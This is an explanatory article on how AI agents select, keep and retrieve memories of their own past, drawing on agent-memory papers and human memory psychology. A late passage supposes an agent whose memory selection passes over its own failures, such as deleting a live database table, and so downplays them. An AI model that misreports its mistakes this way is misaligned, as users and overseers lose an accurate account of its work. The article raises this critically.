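# Autobiographical memory in AI agents: how episodes are selected, kept and retold

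## How an AI agent keeps a record of its past

Autobiographical memory in AI agents is the lasting record that some AI systems keep of what they did and what happened to them, together with the rules for which events they record, keep and use again. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps and often over many separate sessions. After some weeks of work, its record can hold thousands of entries, far more than it can use at once, so a rule or a model has to pick which ones the agent acts on. Some designs favour surprising events, others favour useful or emotionally intense ones, and others let the agent decide.

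### Why the model needs a store outside itself

A language model holds information in two places. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that store its general knowledge and habits, and ordinary use does not change them. Everything else, such as instructions, conversation and tool results, has to fit in the context window, the limited text that the model can read at one time. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains that when a session ends or the window fills up, the model loses its observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning and has no built-in way to recall them.

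*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes the usual cycle, in which an agent takes a task, reasons, calls tools, returns an answer and resets. The reset makes the agent easier to check, since a developer who has checked the current prompt and permissions has checked nearly everything. But it also makes the agent repeat work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week and every Monday relearns the directory layout, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

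Developers could train each day's experience into the model's weights, but this is expensive, can overwrite what the model already knew, and makes individual facts hard to find or delete. They could instead keep the history in a larger context window. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a window of one million tokens (word fragments) for Anthropic's model of November 2026. But the computation required rises with the square of the text's length, Du points out, and models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near either end. Summarising older history makes room but loses details. In Du's illustration, an agent with 50 interactions a day puts a week's history through at least three rounds of summary, and an instruction from the first day never to call the live database directly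 may survive the first round but be lost by the third.

Most deployed agents therefore keep a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model that outlast the session. Du writes the arrangement as a pair of equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action aₜ based on its current input xₜ, its goals gₜ and what the reading function R retrieves from the memory Mₜ. The function U then updates the memory using the action, the feedback oₜ and any reward rₜ. Because each action depends on the memory and also affects what it holds next, one bad entry can mislead an agent for many steps.

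### What makes a record autobiographical

Research on agent memory borrows its categories from psychology. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, define episodic memory as the lasting store of particular events, each with its time and circumstances. Semantic memory holds facts and concepts that are not tied to any occasion. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as a tested routine for finding and citing a source. Du shows how episodes can turn into facts. If a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, the agent has three episodes, which it may later reduce to the single fact that this user writes the day first.

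Autobiographical memory requires more than a log of dated events. Huang and colleagues treat it as a composite of the simpler kinds of memory, and recent philosophical work describes what it needs. First, the system must regard the events as part of its own past, as Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) argue in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*. This excludes much of what products call memory, such as a file of the user's allergies and birthdays, which is about someone else. Second, the episodes need an order in time. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes episodic memory as the autobiographical, time-indexed store. Third, the episodes must affect what the agent does later. A remembered failure should change the next attempt and a remembered promise should constrain later choices, so that the agent stays consistent from one session to the next. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, current agents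 tend to lack this kind of memory across long sessions.

Yoshizawa and Kanai propose a test of ownership. An experimenter reassigns a commitment in the agent's memory store to a different agent without changing its content. If ownership matters, the choices that depend on that commitment should change. A memory doesn't have to be accurate for the agent to own it, since people misremember too, and an agent that starts out with an invented history still holds that history as its own.

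*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) sets stricter conditions, which include organising events by their significance and using them to update expectations and commitments. It also considers whether a retrieved memory changes the system in a lasting way or only adds words to the prompt. The paper discusses an objection from Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher, who argue that self-continuity depends on moment-to-moment bodily self-monitoring and that no archive of episodes can supply this. Even if they are right about selfhood, an agent can still have an autobiographical record in the plainer sense of a lasting collection of episodes and summaries that it treats as its own past.

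### Four points at which significance can act

Suppose a coding agent is asked to clear a test database but connects to the live one by mistake and deletes the customer table. It notices the error, restores a backup and reports what happened. The episode's significance can determine what happens to the memory of it at four points: writing, retention, consolidation and retrieval.

To record an event, the software first turns it into an entry. Some current systems have a write gate, which admits the entry to the active store or rejects it. The software may also attach a significance score, a number for how much the episode matters, which papers also call importance, salience or value. The score is a self-grade if the agent or a closely related model supplies it. In this case, the agent would be scoring the significance of its own mistake.

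When space runs out, a retention rule decides which stored episodes to drop, and an accident that has not come up for months may seem not worth keeping. Consolidation later merges, summarises or promotes stored episodes into longer-lasting memory. It might combine the deleted table incident with two near misses into a lesson about checking the connection first, and lose the date, the table's name and the question of who had configured the connection. At retrieval, when the agent faces a new task, the software ranks the entries to choose which few go into the context window.

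Errors at some of these points are easier to undo than at others. An entry that ranks badly now can still rank well later, but one that a gate rejected or a retention rule deleted is lost unless someone kept a raw log. An error in a summary can be corrected if the originals still exist and the summary keeps its provenance, the information about where a memory came from and who wrote it. Curation means choosing, rewriting or deleting any part of the record, whether a rule, a model or a person does it.

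Research has focused most on retrieval, where mistakes are easier to correct. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of memory each one addresses, and counted 269 for retrieval, 200 for writing, 128 for organising stored material and 66 for forgetting. They found systems that choose what to write by its salience or compression value, but no widely used criterion that also considers whether an entry records its authority and source.

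### Generative Agents

The historical starting point is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a town of 25 characters, all run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each character had a memory stream, a list of plain-language entries, each with a time of creation and a time of last access. The stream held everything the character perceived, even an empty refrigerator, as well as its plans. The researchers also wrote a paragraph of background for each character and split it into separate starting memories. John Lin, the pharmacist, therefore began the simulation with memories of neighbours he had never met in it, which is the kind of invented history that Yoshizawa and Kanai allow.

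As each entry arrived, the software prompted the language model to rate its "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10. The prompt gave brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave cleaning up the room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The scale is closer to a measure of emotional weight than of usefulness, and the model rated each entry from a single line of text.

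Generative Agents stores every observation in its stream, even those with low ratings, so it has no write gate. It uses the ratings only to rank entries at retrieval and to trigger reflection, a periodic summary step. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes the stream as an append-only log, meaning that software adds entries without removing old ones.

The ranking combines recency, importance and relevance. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the entry was last retrieved, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is the 1-to-10 rating. Relevance is the embedding similarity between the entry and the current situation. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the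 two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

The software rescaled each quantity across all the memories, so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1, and then added them up:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The top-ranked entries that fitted into the context window went into the prompt.

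### Three memories and one query

Three weeks after its accident, the coding agent is about to change the structure of the live orders database, and its prompt has room for one memory. The ratings and similarities below are invented. The decay factor and the formula come from Park and colleagues, but time is measured in real hours instead of game hours. Each cell shows the raw value, then the rescaled one.

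| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the live customer table by mistake | 504 | 0.08 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Renamed a column in the orders report | 2 | 0.99 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Team meeting moved to Thursday | 48 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.92 |

The old accident ranks first despite having the lowest possible recency score. Without the importance score, the accident would score 1.00 and the renamed column, at 1.58, would go into the prompt instead. The result also depends on the model rating the accident's importance accurately. If the model had given it a 1, the rescaled importance values would have been 0, 0.5 and 1 from top to bottom, and the accident would have ranked last, behind the meeting.

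Retrieving a memory also makes it more likely to be retrieved again. Retrieving the accident resets its recency, so if the same query came an hour later, the entry would have the highest recency of the three and a perfect score of 3.00. Because the scaling is relative, it can also exaggerate small differences. In the town, which ran for two game days, raw recency could not fall below about 0.79, but rescaling spread the values over the whole range from 0 to 1.

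### Reflection, and what the experiment tested

The software also summed the importance ratings of recent events and started a reflection whenever the total passed 150, roughly two or three times a day. Seventy-six events rated 2 would be enough, or nineteen rated 8. The model received the 100 latest entries and proposed the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them. The software used these questions as retrieval queries, and the model drew five insights from the retrieved entries, citing the evidence for each. The software then added the insights to the stream with pointers to their sources, and later reflections could build on them. This consolidated the memories without removing the original entries.

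For example, when asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, the character Klaus first named Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often but only in passing. When he could draw on reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by believability, then converted the ranks into ratings on a scale similar to chess ratings. The full system scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without access to the memory stream. Answers that crowd workers wrote in character scored 22.95. According to Du's survey, removing reflection made behaviour degenerate within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues did not rerun the town without reflection. The reduced versions answered questions using memories that the full system had gathered.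 The experiment supports the system as a whole but does not show how much the 1-to-10 importance rating contributed, because no condition removed that rating alone.

The characters did not always recall what they had stored. Rajiv said he had not followed the local election closely, though he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election at Isabella's party but not the entry in which he learned of the party, so he was unsure whether there would be one. Characters also embellished what they recalled. Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement "tomorrow", which she and Sam had never discussed. Outright invention was rarer. Of 453 answers about whether one character knew another, 6 were false.

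According to Du, ranking by several signals at once, instead of by similarity alone, remains influential in later designs. A month after Generative Agents appeared, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, applied selection to what an agent keeps, using the decay rule R = e^(−t/S). Here t is the time since an entry was last recalled, and the strength S starts at 1 and increases by 1 with each recall. They adapted the rule from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve and called the result "exploratory and highly simplified".

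## Studies of human autobiographical memory

Ebbinghaus, whose forgetting curve MemoryBank borrowed, memorised lists of meaningless syllables in the 1880s and tested himself after various delays. It is doubtful whether experiments like his test memory of events at all. Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the term episodic memory in 1972, at first assumed that they did, but had changed his mind by 1983. In *Episodic Memory* (2002), he explains that the experimenters asked people what was on a list but hardly ever where or when they had met an item, and took a correct answer as proof that the person consciously remembered seeing it.

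Designers of agent memory also borrow from other research on people, including work on emotion and the self, and the original findings have complications.

### Episodic memory and the feeling of re-experiencing

Tulving first defined episodic memory by its content alone, much as agent researchers do now. In 1985 he added autonoetic (self-knowing) consciousness to the definition, meaning the awareness of reliving something from one's own past. A woman may know that she visited Rome at age four because her parents told her. Unless she can relive some of the visit, she has no episodic memory of it in this later sense.

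Tulving relied heavily on a patient, K.C., who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident at the age of 30. K.C. kept his normal intelligence and language and could still play chess and the organ. He knew the make and colour of a car he had once owned, and how long the drive to his parents' summer cottage took in weekend traffic. But he could not recollect any event from his life except those of the last minute or two. He also could not say what he would do later that day, which led Tulving to suggest that people use the same sense of time to remember the past and imagine the future.

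An agent that reads its own memory store is in some ways like K.C., an amnesic patient who knew facts about his life but could not recall experiencing the events. The agent finds true statements about its past in the store. The store can also record times and places, which is enough for Tulving's 1972 definition of episodic memory but not for his later one, which requires consciously re-experiencing the event. In a 1983 table comparing semantic and episodic memory, Tulving rated semantic memory "excellent" for artificial intelligence and episodic memory "questionable".

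De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, argues that episodic memory doesn't require the feeling of reliving an event. He cites M.L., a man who could recall events after a brain injury but felt oddly distant from them. People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, rate their memories as much less vivid than other people do, yet their memories are about as accurate or only slightly less so. A defender of Tulving could reply that these people are using semantic memory, but if semantic memory can handle particular events, there would be little reason to separate it from episodic memory.

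De Brigard also doubts that anyone has measured the feeling properly. Researchers usually ask people whether they "remember" an item or just "know" it, but Umanath and Coane found that only memory experts use these words roughly as Tulving does. Some of De Brigard's own cases have little evidence behind them, and he warns that one, R.B., has no proper clinical report. The aphantasia results are stronger because they come from groups of people in several studies. De Brigard would go back to defining episodic memory by the information it handles, and use experiments to find out when a feeling accompanies recall. Under that definition, researchers can test an agent for episodic memory without settling whether it experiences anything.

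### The self-memory system

The self-memory system is an influential account of how people select their memories. In *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000) describe memories as temporary constructions. A person builds one from stored knowledge in response to a cue, and current goals influence what it includes. They call these goals and the control processes that serve them the "working self".

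*The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004) revised the model and set out its layers. The top layer is the life story schema, a person's understanding of how a life normally goes in their culture. The next is lifetime periods, such as graduate school or the early years of a marriage, followed by general events, which group related occasions. *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self* gives the example of driving to class in the mornings. The lowest layer holds episodic memories, the sights, thoughts and feelings of an experience that lasted seconds, minutes or hours. A separate "conceptual self" holds beliefs that aren't tied to a date, such as "I am a practical person". A deliberate search usually starts among the general events, and the upper layers then guide it down to a particular episode.

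In this model, people form an episodic memory when they switch from one goal to another, for instance when they finish a phone call and start to cook. Most of these memories disappear quickly, many possibly during the next sleep. A few last because they are relevant to the person's goals, and these join the upper layers slowly, perhaps over as long as two years.

Conway and colleagues think that two demands on memory always compete. Correspondence is the need for a record that matches what happened. Someone who could not recall locking the front door would keep going back to lock it. Coherence is the need for a stable account of who one is, and it can lead a person to distort or suppress memories that undermine the current self. Correspondence matters most over the first day or so, while the person is still acting on a related goal, but coherence matters more later, when the surviving episodes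 mainly support the life story. In the paper's example, a man who considers himself practical and not intellectual may remember his time at university as mostly negative and may most easily recall the episodes that confirm this.

The evidence fits the model but does not prove its causal claims. Thorne, Cutting and Skaw interviewed young adults twice over six months about important relationships, and found moderately consistent themes even when people chose different episodes the second time. Moffitt and Singer found that the feelings attached to people's most personally important memories depended on how those memories related to their most desired goals. Both results would also appear if people led lives with recurring themes and formed their goals in response. The model allows influence in both directions. As Rathbone (2024) summarises it, the working self determines which memories are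 accessible, while stored knowledge limits the beliefs and goals a person can realistically hold.

Generative Agents reproduces part of this structure. Its reflections are a level above particular episodes, much as general events are in human memory. But its ranking formula has no term for the character's long-term goals or self-image. Adding one would bring the design closer to the human model and also introduce the pull towards coherence.

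### Emotional arousal and consolidation

Consolidation in an agent's memory store involves rewriting text, but in brain research the word means the process that, over the hours and days after an event, makes a new memory last. The neuroscientist James McGaugh proposed that emotional arousal strengthens this process. During an arousing event, the body releases stress hormones, which act together with the amygdala, a small brain region that responds to emotional material. The amygdala then influences the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories of events.

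Adrenaline rises more with some stressors than with others. According to *Making Memories Matter*, placing a rat in an unfamiliar environment doubles the adrenaline in its blood, a foot shock raises it four- to tenfold depending on strength, and immersion in water can raise it twentyfold. Adrenaline injected near the time of training improves later memory in rats and in people. The timing of the benefit also supports McGaugh's account. *Enhanced mnemonic discrimination for emotional memories* reports that most human studies find better memory for arousing material after days or weeks, but not immediately or shortly after learning. If people remembered emotional events better only because they paid more attention to them, the advantage should already appear in an immediate test.

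In 1994 Larry Cahill, McGaugh and colleagues used a drug to test the role of the hormones. Healthy young adults watched a series of slides with either a neutral story or an arousing one, in which, as O'Carroll describes it, a boy has a serious accident. Some of them had taken propranolol, which blocks one type of receptor for adrenaline and related hormones. *Memory for emotional material*, by O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, reports that a single 40 mg dose significantly reduced delayed recall of the emotional material but not of the matched neutral material. The Los Angeles Times article *UCI Study Ties Memory to Emotion* reported that people who took the drug responded as emotionally as the others when asked immediately afterwards, and that only their later recall suffered. So people can feel equally strongly about an event and still differ in how well they remember it.

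*Tell me why* describes a trade-off in which people remember the gist of an emotional event better but forget its details more often. *Motivation Matters* traces the idea to Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis, under which arousal reduces the number of things a person can take in at once, so people encode the centre of the scene better and the edges worse. An engineer who had deleted a live customer table would probably remember doing it for years, but she might soon forget which colleague had set up the connection, though that could be the detail needed to prevent a repeat.

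### Memories of September 11

In 1977 Roger Brown and James Kulik coined the term flashbulb memory for the vivid, lasting memory of how one heard about a shocking public event, such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They assumed that such memories were accurate and tried to explain why. Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin later tested that assumption.

*Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (Talarico and Rubin, 2003) compares students' memories of the September 11 attacks with their memories of everyday events. On 12 September 2001, 54 students at Duke University described how they had heard about the attacks the previous morning. They also described an everyday event from the preceding few days, such as a party or a study session, and rated both memories on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7. Talarico and Rubin then divided the students at random into three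 groups of 18 and questioned each group only once more, after 1, 6 or 32 weeks, so repeated testing could not keep the memories fresh.

Two raters compared the accounts detail by detail. They counted a detail as consistent if a student first said that "a friend" had been there and later said "Sue", but as inconsistent if the name changed from "Mike" to "Sue". The last three rows of the table compare the later groups with the group that returned after one week, using Talarico and Rubin's corrections to make the groups comparable.

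| Measure | September 11 | Everyday event |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity, first session | 5.31 | 2.64 |
| Came to mind as a coherent story | 4.68 | 3.61 |
| Thought or talked about | 5.23 | 2.46 |
| Consistent details lost by week 6 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Consistent details lost by week 32 | 2.67 | 3.15 |
| Inconsistent details gained by week 32 | 1.38 | 1.67 |

The students' accounts of September 11 lost consistency at about the same rate as their accounts of a party, and the small differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. But the students' ratings of how vivid the memory was, how strongly they relived the event and how much they believed the memory was accurate fell over time only for the everyday event, and stayed high for September 11. Students also increasingly pictured the everyday event as an outside observer would, while they still saw September 11 through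 their own eyes.

The correlations do not clearly show that more emotion brings more confidence. No emotion rating from the first day predicted how consistent a student's September 11 memory would be. Students who reported stronger bodily reactions on the first day, such as a pounding heart, tended to be slightly less sure later that the memory was accurate (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had gone over the memory more often tended to be more sure (0.29). Both correlations are modest and come from a search through many possible correlations in a small sample. The contrast between the two kinds of event is a safer finding, and retelling may explain part of it.

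Later work supports the main result. In *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, Talarico and Rubin (2007) found the same pattern over a year. Hirst (2015) followed memories of September 11 for ten years. People forgot quickly in the first year and very little after that, and they remained confident throughout. Talarico (2024) reviews the field in *Flashbulb Memory* and concludes that errors are as common in flashbulb memories as in ordinary ones.

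Curci and Conway defend the older idea on two grounds. Researchers can rarely check the private circumstances in which someone heard the news, so they rely on substitutes such as consistency. A person could also form a lasting memory of a special kind and still get parts of it wrong. The first point is fair, and Talarico and Rubin accept a version of it. Although matching accounts may both be false, at least one of two conflicting accounts must be wrong. Conflicting accounts can therefore show that a vivid and confident memory can be wrong, but not the exact error rate.

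### Memory that favours the self

The best-known account of self-serving bias in memory is Anthony Greenwald's *The Totalitarian Ego* (1980), which compared the self to a totalitarian state that rewrites its own history. According to Greenwald, people remember themselves as more central to events than they were. They also take credit for good outcomes and avoid blame for bad ones, which he called "beneffectance", and they resist changing their beliefs, partly by misremembering what they used to think. He argued that these biases persist because they keep a large body of knowledge organised, much as a scientific theory survives by accommodating findings that don't fit it easily. The article reviewed other people's experiments, so its support depends on how reliable each of those effects is.

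#### Poorer recall of criticism

Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green (2000) asked people to read descriptions of behaviour and imagine that they applied either to themselves or to someone called Chris. In a surprise test, people recalled relatively few of the unflattering behaviours that concerned important traits, such as trustworthiness, when these were about themselves, but not when they were about Chris. Sedikides and Green called this mnemic neglect. Using imaginary feedback let them control what people read, but it hurt much less than real criticism would.

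Other researchers have found a similar pattern with lists of adjectives. Participants decide whether each word describes them and later recall as many words as they can. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of 74 people, the combination of a word's pleasantness and its fit with the self accounted for about a quarter of the variation in recall. *Self-Referential Processing and Resting-State Functional MRI Connectivity of Cortical Midline Structures* found that both brain tumour patients and healthy people remembered flattering words they had accepted and unflattering words they had rejected better than the other two combinations. This matters for the self-memory system because, if recall depended on coherence alone, people would have good recall of any word they accept as true of themselves, including unflattering ones. Recall also seems to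 depend partly on a preference for favourable information about oneself.

Results from other samples limit the claim. *Self-Serving Episodic Memory Biases* found that most people recalled negative words better if they had judged the words to be true of themselves. The only exception was a group of "repressors", people who report little anxiety but score high on defensiveness, and the gap did not widen after two days. In *Get out of my head*, 34 people received feedback about how others saw them and remembered it about as well when it clashed with their self-image as when it matched. The effect also depends on the test. *How females think about themselves* found that participants recalled flattering self-descriptive words early and negative words they had rejected as self-descriptions late, so a short test would exaggerate the bias. This suggests that the bias reflects how easily people retrieve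 memories more than a loss of unflattering ones.

#### Feelings that fade unevenly

The fading affect bias is the tendency for unpleasant emotions attached to memories to fade faster than pleasant ones. It does not concern whether the memories themselves survive. Richard Walker, John Skowronski and Charles Thompson drew attention to it in 2003, and *A Fading Affect Bias First* traces it to earlier diary studies, in which people recorded events and their feelings at the time and rated them again later. The participants also recalled more pleasant events than unpleasant ones. According to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*, the difference in fading appears within 12 hours, stays constant for three months and then grows.

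Many studies ask people, without using a diary, to rate how an event felt then and how it feels now, often from −3 to +3. The difference between the ratings measures the change, so if someone rates a quarrel at −3 for then and 0 for now, the feeling has faded by three points. The first rating is itself a memory and may be biased, as *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator* discusses. Diary studies avoid this problem and also find the fading affect bias. Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, asked people directly how the feeling had changed. They also point out that the bias is an average. The feeling attached to some memories stays the same, while for others it grows stronger or switches between good and bad.

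#### A worse past self

Self-serving memory can also make the past look bad. In *From Chump to Champ* (2001), Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones, which makes the present self look better by comparison. In one study, students believed they had improved since the start of a term, although the ratings they gave at the time showed no improvement. People may also learn and mature, so a harsh view of one's younger self is sometimes correct. Ratings made at the time can distinguish real progress from imagined progress, but most people have no such record of themselves.

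#### Do the biases do any good?

Some psychologists regard these effects as healthy. In *Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories*, Walker, Yancu and Skowronski (2014) reported three studies, one using diaries, in which more anxious people showed a weaker fading affect bias. Walker and colleagues interpret the bias as a coping mechanism that anxiety disrupts. The studies are correlational, so slow-fading bad feelings might equally make people anxious. A mood experiment by Josephson, Singer and Salovey, described by Conway and colleagues, lends the coping interpretation some support. People without depression tended to recall positive memories to recover from an induced bad mood, while mildly depressed people did so less.

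If the bias serves to protect a person's mood, there is little reason to copy it into an agent. An agent that does database work has no obvious need to feel better about an accident, and its users are worse off if it plays the accident down.

### Forgetting as an adaptation

Designers can learn more from a different defence of imperfect memory, which is that people seem to forget roughly what they are least likely to need. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), John Anderson and Lael Schooler asked how likely a piece of information is to be needed again, given when it last came up. They counted words in *New York Times* headlines, words that parents spoke to children, and the senders of one researcher's email. In all three, the odds of an item reappearing fell steeply soon after its last appearance and then more and more slowly. The odds were higher for items that had appeared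 more often. Human forgetting follows much the same curve.

The curve is close to a power function, with retention proportional to t^(−d), where t is the time since the last use and d sets the speed of forgetting. With d at 0.5, a common choice in psychological models, retention between day 1 and day 30 drops to 18% of its starting value. Under MemoryBank's exponential rule, e^(−t/S), with t in days and S at its initial value of 1, it drops to less than a trillionth. The September 11 studies also found early loss followed by a long levelling off. A designer who wants human-like forgetting should probably not use a plain exponential, unless recalls raise S quickly enough to compensate.

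The argument does not account for rare events that cause serious harm. Someone may delete a live database table only once in two years, so a rule based on past frequency gives the memory almost no chance of being needed, even though forgetting it would be harmful. Emotion may help people remember such events. *A vagal route to memory* describes emotions as tags for events that matter to survival, such as threats and rewards. But researchers have not yet combined the two accounts. ACT-R, Anderson's computational theory of the mind, has no specific mechanism for how emotion affects memory, according to *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, although researchers have proposed additions.

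### What a system that copied these mechanisms should do

Suppose a designer gives emotional episodes a higher significance score and protects high-scoring entries from deletion. If the human findings carry over, the agent will keep its dramatic episodes longer and rely on them more, even though they are no more accurate than dull ones. The reason would be simpler than in people. Stored text does not decay, so a false but dramatic entry survives word for word, and the model reads it again at each retrieval, much as people revisit a memory by retelling it. If the agent rewrites its entries while summarising them, the central event should survive better than the circumstances around it. A designer can test these predictions by keeping the raw log and comparing dramatic and routine entries against it, a check that researchers could not run on the students' memories.

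The self-memory system leads to a second prediction, that an agent which uses a description of itself to choose memories should favour those that fit the description, whether or not they are flattering. An agent whose profile describes it as careful with live data would tend to pass over the deleted table, while one whose profile describes it as error-prone would keep bringing up the deletion and overlook a hundred clean runs. In both cases, the chosen memories would then support the profile that helped select them. A preference for good news would be a separate effect, and an experimenter could tell the two apart by giving the same episodes to agents with favourable and unfavourable profiles. The bias is self-serving if both agents drop their failures, and it comes from coherence if each keeps whatever matches its profile.

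## Experiments on deciding what to write down

A write gate acts before any other rule in an agent's memory, when an event has just happened and nobody knows which later task might depend on it. In the general form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the software stores an event e only if

importance(e) > τ

where τ is a threshold. The importance can come from how improbable the event was in its context, from the size of a reward or penalty, or from a rating that a model gives on a scale of 1 to 10.

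Generative Agents stored everything, but later designers had two reasons to be more selective. Trivial entries crowd out useful ones at retrieval, and some newer systems also make model calls for everything they write. Mem0 uses a model to decide whether to add, update, delete or ignore each batch of new facts. A-MEM uses one to write structured notes, link them to older notes and revise the older ones. Several experiments below use these two systems for comparison.

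### Novelty

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest similarity between the new entry and any stored entry. If the closest stored entry has a similarity of 0.8, the novelty is 0.2. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as one of five signals in deciding what to store.

Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that the closest entry is not enough, because a subject that many entries already cover is less novel than one with a single entry nearby. Their gate therefore considers all N stored entries, where simᵢ is the similarity to entry i:

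s = (1/κ) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(κ · simᵢ)]

novelty = (1 − s) / 2

The number κ sets how strongly the nearest entries dominate the sum, and the software estimates κ from how tightly the stored entries cluster. Suppose κ is 10 and the store holds four entries. One candidate has similarities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10 to them, and another has 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The simple rule gives both candidates a novelty of 0.20, while SAGE gives 0.135 for the first and 0.169 for the second.

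SAGE ignores a candidate that scores below a threshold and adds one that scores at least 0.025 above it. Only candidates in between go to a language model, which merges them with an existing entry. At a threshold of 0.14, SAGE would ignore the first candidate in the example and add the second without calling the model. The threshold falls as the store becomes denser, because new entries then tend to be closer to old ones.

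Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people, each with about 600 turns and 200 questions. They compared it with Mem0, using the same model in both systems. With each of seven small open models, SAGE scored between 0.03 and 2.4 points higher out of 100 on overlap with the reference answers. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the gate cut the cost of writing from $1.24 to $0.36, but a model that judged the answers accepted 52.2% of SAGE's and 53.5% of Mem0's. So the gate mainly saves money, and a model that can already make sensible decisions about its memory gains little else from it.

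With GPT-4o-mini, SAGE trailed Mem0 most on questions about time, scoring 35.4% against 42.7%. The smaller models did not show this gap on average, so it may not be a general effect. But novelty gates have an obvious weakness with repeated events. If the coding agent nearly deletes the live database a second time, the new entry will resemble the old one and the gate may discard it, leaving no record that the problem recurred. Anderson and Schooler found that people are more likely to need information that has come up often, so repetition is a reason to keep some record of the new event. A designer could have the software add the new date to the old entry.

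### Surprise

Surprise is how much an event differs from what a model expected, and novelty is how much it differs from what is already in the memory store. If a nightly backup fails for the second time in a year, the failure is no longer novel, but it is still surprising because hundreds of backups have succeeded in between.

Two earlier systems used surprise inside the language model instead of in a separate store. EM-LLM, by Fountas and colleagues, divides a long text into events wherever the model assigns the next words a low enough probability. Titans, by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, has a block of weights that keeps changing while the model is in use, and it changes more when the input causes a large prediction error. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such a memory has no separate entries, so nobody can delete one item or trace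 an answer back to its source. That makes Titans a poor fit for an autobiographical record, though the principle of giving surprising input more weight in memory still applies.

Surprise can be used to detect new input very accurately. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), which applies a gate to identifying who is speaking, cites an earlier detector that separated familiar from new inputs with an AUC of 0.966. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen new input ranks above a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 means guessing. It doesn't measure whether an input is worth remembering, and a new input may not be.

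A robot memory experiment in *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether surprising moments are useful later. It used recordings from a robot that moved around a university campus. At each moment, a video model called V-JEPA-2 turns the last 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers. The software compares each number with its average over the preceding 64 lists and divides the difference by that number's usual variation. The surprise score is the average of the results, and it rises when the scene changes in a way that would not be expected from the recent past. Because the score is based on these numbers instead of raw pixels, rustling leaves don't count as a surprise.

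The software stores a short episode at each peak above

threshold = median + 1.48 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a score and the median. Suppose seven scores are 0.9, 1.0, 2.0, 1.1, 0.8, 5.0 and 1.0. Their median is 1.0 and their MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is about 1.15 and both peaks, 2.0 and 5.0, pass. A threshold of the mean plus one standard deviation would be about 3.09, and the large peak would have caused the gate to miss the smaller one.

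Gorlo and colleagues then asked questions about the recordings, such as the colour of the hat worn by someone who had opened a door. Every version of the system had the same map of the surroundings. Three versions also stored the same number of episodes, chosen at regular intervals, at random or by how surprising they were.

| Episodes stored | Questions answered correctly | Average error about time (minutes) | Average error about place (metres) |
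|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 1.79 | 41.8 |
| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 1.94 | 40.3 |
| At random | 76.1% | 1.97 | 41.3 |
| At moments of surprise | 79.6% | 1.51 | 36.6 |

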